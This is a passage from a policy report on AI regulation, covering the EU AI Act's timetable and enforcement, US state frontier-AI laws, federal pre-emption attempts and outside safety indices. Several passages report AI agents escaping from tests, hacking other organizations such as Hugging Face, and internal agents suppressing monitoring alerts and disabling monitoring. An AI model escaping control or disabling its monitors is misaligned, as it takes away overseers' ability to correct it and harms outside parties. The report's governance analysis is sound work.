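xAI's signature also shows how little the safety chapter covers everyday harms. Five months after xAI said it would sign, X users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. Sexual images made without consent are not among the four risks that every signer has to assess, and the EU responded with a new ban.

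### The timetable and who wanted to change it

The Act's main dates, after an amendment in July 2026, are these:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First eight bans, including on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
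| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, originally due August 2, 2027 |

The duties did not yet apply to GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, because the model came out in 2024 and older models got two extra years to comply.

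In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Several governments also wanted a delay.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, still opposed delaying the AI Act in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). She stressed that the technical standards had to be ready and national regulators in place. Two months later, the Commission proposed a postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The delay followed industry complaints that the rules could impede innovation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

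The official reason for the delay was that the system wasn't ready. Standards set out in detail how to meet a legal requirement, and without them a firm selling software for screening job applicants would have to guess. The Commission therefore proposed linking the new start date to the readiness of the standards (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). National regulators were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their central contact point for AI enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

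The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the dates in the table. National Law Review reported that it entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although the companies had asked for that too. Those duties already had a finished Code and a regulator in place. This suggests that the high-risk rules were postponed partly because preparations were incomplete, since lobbying alone would not explain why the companies got only half of what they wanted.

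For now, the Act puts more pressure on companies that supply models than on companies that use them for high-risk purposes. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications gets 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply. Laufer and colleagues warned about the reverse arrangement, in which a weak rule that applies only to the downstream company lets the upstream company stop contributing to safety.

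The same amendment added the ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) treats this ban as separate from the one on child abuse material. Banned practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban had applied for only a few days by early December 2026, too short a time to show whether it works.

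### Enforcement so far

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a written answer by Virkkunen that puts the number of staff working on AI safety at 40. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

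The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks between the AI Office and providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This approach had mixed results during the first year, when the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of their training data.

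The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Virkkunen's account is consistent with that date. In an interview published two days later, she said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, many of which had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

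Some reports date the first requests to October because the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic that month for information about agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

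By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

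As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding, restriction or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. It was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

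An investigation would face a difficult legal question, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, or that the exemption does not cover a model already on sale. The exemption makes sense if a test can hurt nobody outside the laboratory, but its drafters probably did not anticipate agents that break out and attack other companies.

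### What a fine would cost

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model, which one can write as

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The 3 percent figure is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for every large frontier developer.

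Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could be at most $138 million. Its quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $16.8 billion in the third. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $138 million in about 18 hours.

A fine in 2027 could be much larger because it would depend on 2026 revenue. If revenue in the fourth quarter only equals revenue in the third, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. That is eight days of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or 29 percent of the increase in revenue from one quarter to the next.

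Such a fine fails to deter haste if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it (G > p × F), the condition for breaking a rule that Hendrycks's argument implies. Suppose that skipping some tests lets a company of this size release a model early and gain a tenth of that quarterly increase, or $520 million. The $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the gain only if the company put its chance of paying the maximum above 35 percent. The $138 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if the company were certain to pay it. These sums overstate the gain because they count revenue rather than profit. They also overstate the threat of a fine, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would rarely impose the maximum.

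Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, a ban on selling there would cost it about $3.4 billion in revenue every quarter, more than twice that fine. But withdrawing a widely used model would hurt European companies that depend on it, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would impose a ban. In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, because of national-security concerns about its hacking ability. According to MLex (2026), Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, said such restrictions show how quickly technological dependence can become a strategic vulnerability.

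Smaller penalties may matter more in daily practice. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer an information request. The Commission would first send a second request, according to Euractiv. It can therefore fine an uncooperative company without having to prove that a model is dangerous.

### What developers changed

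Incident reports are the best evidence that the Act has had an effect. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about the summer's escapes before the public heard of them, according to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post. The officials were better placed to know what the companies had told the Commission, though they also had a reason to look informed.

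If the officials are right, the companies reported before the Commission could fine them, though that power was only days or weeks away. They may also have wanted to give their own account before the story became public. Still, this differs from the United States, where Merken and Scarcella found no comparable duty.

The law has also begun to affect access to models. Earlier in 2026, European officials who wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities depended on the developers' goodwill, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI offered access, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to it when a Commission spokesman compared the two, KFGO reported. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Since August, the Commission has been able to require access when it evaluates a model.

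Changes to safety frameworks are harder to attribute to the Code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code listed it as a risk that every signer must assess. The timing is consistent with the Code's influence, but the company had been researching manipulation for years. xAI published a finished framework in August 2025, weeks after saying it would sign the safety chapter, but it had released a draft that February.

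Much of the Code also describes what leading developers already said they did. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found similar statements from at least five of them for most of the safety measures. This overlap limits how much change can be credited to the Code, and public statements don't prove that a company does what it describes. But a signatory that wants to drop one of these practices now has to justify that to a regulator, which makes it harder to do so to keep up with a rival.

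The Act's safety duties have not clearly delayed any frontier model's release in Europe. Apple held back its new AI version of Siri from the EU, but that dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Virkkunen told Axios that nothing in that law blocked the product. Meta withheld some Llama models in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main conflict then was over privacy, and the Act's duties had not begun. The restriction on Mythos applied to foreigners everywhere and was unrelated to EU law. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere in August 2025, five days after the duties took effect.

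### Self-declaration and speed

In November 2026 three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, the rules have a structural weakness because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A provider calculates how much computation it used, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and decides whether a problem was a serious incident. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these claims, especially those about computation and test results.

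If new models are becoming harder to monitor, as the Commission's questions in November suggest, a provider may also honestly report that it found no dangerous behavior when its tests failed to detect it. An outside evaluation might find what the provider missed, but 36 people cannot thoroughly examine every frontier model while developers release new ones every few months. Complaints may help a little, because whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model may know things that a provider's report leaves out. The AI Office has opened a separate confidential channel for each group.

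Industry critics object that the rules slow companies down without making anyone safer. Documentation takes up time that engineers could spend fixing models, and a small developer can spare less of that time than Google can. Legal uncertainty may also lead a company to delay a product in Europe, even if it never says so publicly. However, some of this criticism is about other parts of the law. xAI signed the safety chapter but called the rest of the Code overreach, and the European companies that asked for a pause were largely worried about overlapping rules for high-risk products.

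The claim that the safety duties seriously slowed frontier developers is hard to reconcile with the record of releases, because no developer has named a model that it delayed for this reason. The claim that the rules add no safety is harder to rebut, because the AI Office has not published any case in which it found a dangerous flaw that a developer had missed. More than a year after the duties began, EU officials were warning that fierce competition pushes developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes.

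## US state laws and the attempt to override them

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so since 2024 several states have written their own laws. California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models. Other laws cover particular products, such as companion chatbots, or the use of AI in decisions about jobs and loans. A state law can matter far beyond the state, because no frontier developer would give up its customers in California to avoid the state's rules.

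### Five laws compared

California's SB 53 is the model for the state laws on frontier AI, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which copies much of SB 53 word for word. Yam News's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (2026) describes the main duties under Colorado's new AI law.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
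|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds | Same publication duties; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register with the state and pay toward supervision | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney General, with a new supervisory office | January 1, 2027 |
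| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users who could be misled that they are talking to AI; publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | No cap: users can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, if greater | Injured users | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of automated tools used in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters | Document the tool; notify people; explain adverse decisions within 30 days; offer human review | $20,000 per violation in most cases | Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
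| Texas HB 149 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | Do not build or use AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot correct | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |

SB 53 and RAISE deal only with catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control. Neither law covers a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide, but SB 243 does.

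SB 53 goes further than the EU Act by requiring a large developer's framework to cover its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, the developer must also send California a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 counts a frontier developer as large if it earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so Anthropic, with revenue of $386 million in 2024, would not have counted as large in 2025. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but the law's penalty clause applies only to large ones. This arrangement may have a drawback, since in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model a newcomer with lighter safety duties can catch up with the market leader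 more easily.

Texas's law is easy to comply with because it depends on intent. If a chatbot encourages self-harm but its developer did not intend it to, the developer has not broken the law. Companies also get 60 days to correct a violation before the Attorney General can sue.

### What lawmakers took out

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also required yearly independent audits. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.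 For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

Legislators weakened SB 1047 before passing it. LegiPlex's *California 2023 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarizes an earlier draft that would have created a state division to review developers' annual certifications.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI warned that it could drive companies out of California. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he objected that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether their use was risky. His objection about size has some merit, because a smaller model can also be dangerous.

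Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 to match the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The rewritten bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, but the version Newsom signed that September does not. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

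The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter. Two trade groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law would require little change from it and would bind rivals that had disclosed less. Similarly, in Laufer and colleagues' model, companies can gain from a rule that binds them all.

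New York's bill lost similar provisions. The version that passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offense and from $30 million to $3 million for each repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also does not require third-party audits.

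The lower penalties probably mattered less than the loss of the release ban. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $30 million in about four hours, so neither sum would change a decision about when to release a model. A ban on unsafe releases might have changed one, because a developer could not have treated it as a minor business expense. The remaining requirements are mostly publication and reporting, and a developer can publish the required report on the same day as the model.

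Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the supervisory office's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the office cannot use it to judge whether a model is safe.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law brought back audits after industry pressure had removed them elsewhere. Since developers sell the same models in every state, Californians and New Yorkers could also learn something about the models they use from an audit done for Illinois.

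Companies also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That November it said it would first try to defeat Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, in his race for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The spending shows how much the companies cared about these laws, but it doesn't prove that they caused the changes, since Hochul could have wanted to match California's law anyway.

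### Colorado's law before it began

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's effects. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 after businesses complained about the cost. On May 14, 2026, they repealed and replaced it before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

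PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) defends the new version of Colorado's AI law as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. A company that rejects an applicant has to explain the decision, correct wrong personal data and offer a human review. But these rights help people only after a bad decision, which the old duties were meant to prevent. Many people may also not bother to appeal over a rental application.

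The new law does more to divide responsibility along the supply chain. In a state discrimination suit, developers and deployers share liability according to their fault, but a developer is responsible only if the deployer used the tool as intended. This division avoids the downstream-only rule that Laufer and colleagues warned about. Individuals can't sue under the act itself, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

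The rules may weaken again before they apply. At a hearing in October 2026, technology, banking and other business groups asked the Attorney General to reconsider his draft rules and allow more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. xAI had sued over the old law in April, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended as a result. As of late November, the January 1 start date had not changed.

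xAI has also challenged California. In December 2025 it sued over a separate state law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. Even a duty to publish can therefore provoke a lawsuit if rivals could use the information.

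### The attempt at pre-emption

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors had opposed it, partly because it threatened their states' laws on child safety and faked images.

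*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. This attempt also failed. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them.

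An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. States may still face lawsuits or lose grants under the order. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act.

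States kept legislating despite the threat. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following May. The law firm Sidley, which tracks AI legislation, records a new Pennsylvania law against deceptive AI advertising as late as October 2026. It is harder to tell how many bills legislators softened or never introduced because of the order.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House. Their draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would most obviously affect SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, while laws on how companies use AI, such as Colorado's, might survive. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety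 group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September Congress was unlikely to pass any major AI law before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The elections made a simple override less likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that members of the new Congress want heavy AI regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers light regulation. He sees an opportunity for modest federal rules. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of the five laws in the table.

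Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI models cross state lines, so California's legislature in effect makes policy for people who can't vote in its elections. They also argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies more than Google. The argument is strongest for businesses that use AI to make decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California and Colorado will both start regulating automated decisions on January 1, 2027, with "vastly different thresholds" for who is covered. The argument weakened for frontier developers when New York adopted most of California's text. Both states can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

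The main argument for state action is that there is no federal alternative. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, partly because many were "captive to special interests". A strong national law would fit Hendrycks's remedy better than a set of state laws, because it would bind every developer selling in the country. But a law that overrides the states for three years and puts little in their place would remove a counter-pressure for a long time by this industry's standards.

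### Did frontier developers behave differently?

SB 53 deserves only limited credit for developers' safety frameworks. In the law itself, the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as best practice, though some reported too little. The law's main contribution was to make large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks.

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from weakening its published framework. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the law doesn't rule out competition as a justification. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its older voluntary policy alongside it. Two months later, with SB 53 in force, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development. The law can therefore make some rollbacks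 public and discourage secret ones, but a developer that wants more freedom can promise less. Developers also have a new reason to write vaguely, because the Attorney General can fine them for breaking a precise promise.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but it conceded that the wording it had written was ambiguous.

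The group's second complaint, which is simpler to check, alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of such assessments no later than the release. In both cases, OpenAI had already released the models when the group complained, so a penalty would not have delayed them. Still, outsiders could make these allegations only because the framework was public and binding. No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

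The public can't yet use incident reports to answer the question either, because the reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027, and New York's will follow a year later.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident may also exclude serious events. About 700 experimental OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the attack would count as a critical incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A later discovery comes closer to that description. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI,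 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A court can use the older laws to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties. The penalties under the older laws are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as one violation, the total would be only about $400,000. A court could count violations differently,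 and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices.

The suit came four months after the attack, much faster than the chatbot cases have moved. Bonta had served a subpoena at the end of September while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says OpenAI responded with little more than public material and redacted messages. But the investigation revealed an unpublished count of the incidents, only 27 of which the company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI replies that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It announced some of those safeguards in August, before the subpoena, so the attack is a more likely reason for them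 than the state's investigation.

### Did companion chatbots change?

The largest changes to chatbots for teenagers, including OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, came before SB 243 took effect. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, and he feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors. Character.AI then adopted a nearly total ban for minors on its own app, which suggests that lawsuits and the prospect of tougher laws pushed it further than SB 243 did.

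Companies already under public scrutiny mostly met SB 243's requirements before it passed. The law may matter more for smaller companion apps that families haven't sued and journalists haven't tested. These apps now need a suicide protocol, and a user harmed by the lack of one can sue without first persuading a court that a chatbot is a product. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Referrals could rise because more users are in danger or because chatbots have become better at detecting it.

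## Audits of developers as the race accelerated

Outside groups have graded AI developers repeatedly since 2023, and their scores help show whether safety practices improved or slipped as competition grew. A lawsuit or a new law may also change what a company does, but one such change is poor evidence of a trend.

### Four report cards on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. For each edition, the institute's staff gather public documents, news reports, test results and companies' answers to a survey. Outside experts then grade each company from A+ to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety, which means plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The overall score is the average of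 the six grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
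| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Average of the first six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The six companies graded in every edition gained about half a point in the first year, then lost about a fifth of that gain. No company has earned more than a C+.

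The early gain is hard to interpret because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and replaced part of the panel between the first two editions. OpenAI's grade for current harms rose from D+ to B over the same period, which included the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the increase more likely came from different tests than from safer answers. The grade then fell to C− in December 2025. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributes much of the industry's decline in that area to incidents involving ChatGPT.

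The latest comparison between editions is more reliable because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use, and six of the seven reviewers had also graded the previous edition. Both new indicators belong to current harms, where four of the eight returning companies improved and two got worse. The clearest decline was in risk assessment, which kept the same six indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ there, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba fell to F. The changed criteria therefore explain little of the decline, though reviewers may have become stricter. Some grades also changed because of very small differences in score. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

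At least one safety practice disappeared. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only trials that used human participants to measure biological risks. A year later, the institute found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. The institute also reported that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had used them widely internally. Testing at that stage comes too late for some risks, because agents that escape during internal use can do harm before any release.

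The index has its own biases. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, so a company can lose points for disagreeing with the institute. The institute also has to take most company documents on trust. Mistral's last place is still notable because the company is based in the EU and signed the Code of Practice.

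### Transparency rose, then fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run a second series, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It has 100 indicators, each measuring whether a developer discloses a particular fact, such as where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

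Changes in method explain part of both the 2024 rise and the 2025 fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which let the companies disclose facts they had never published. Wan and colleagues say this accounted for much of the improvement. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and demanded more useful detail. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the 17-point fall.

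Some of the decline in transparency scores occurred because developers disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 percent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Tougher criteria can't fully explain those losses, because IBM faced the same criteria and scored 95, the highest result in any edition.

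The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, sell mainly to businesses, which may have asked for some of this information. None of the three competes at the frontier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one, in which case reputation would act as a minimum standard.

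### The promises made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals kept developing theirs.

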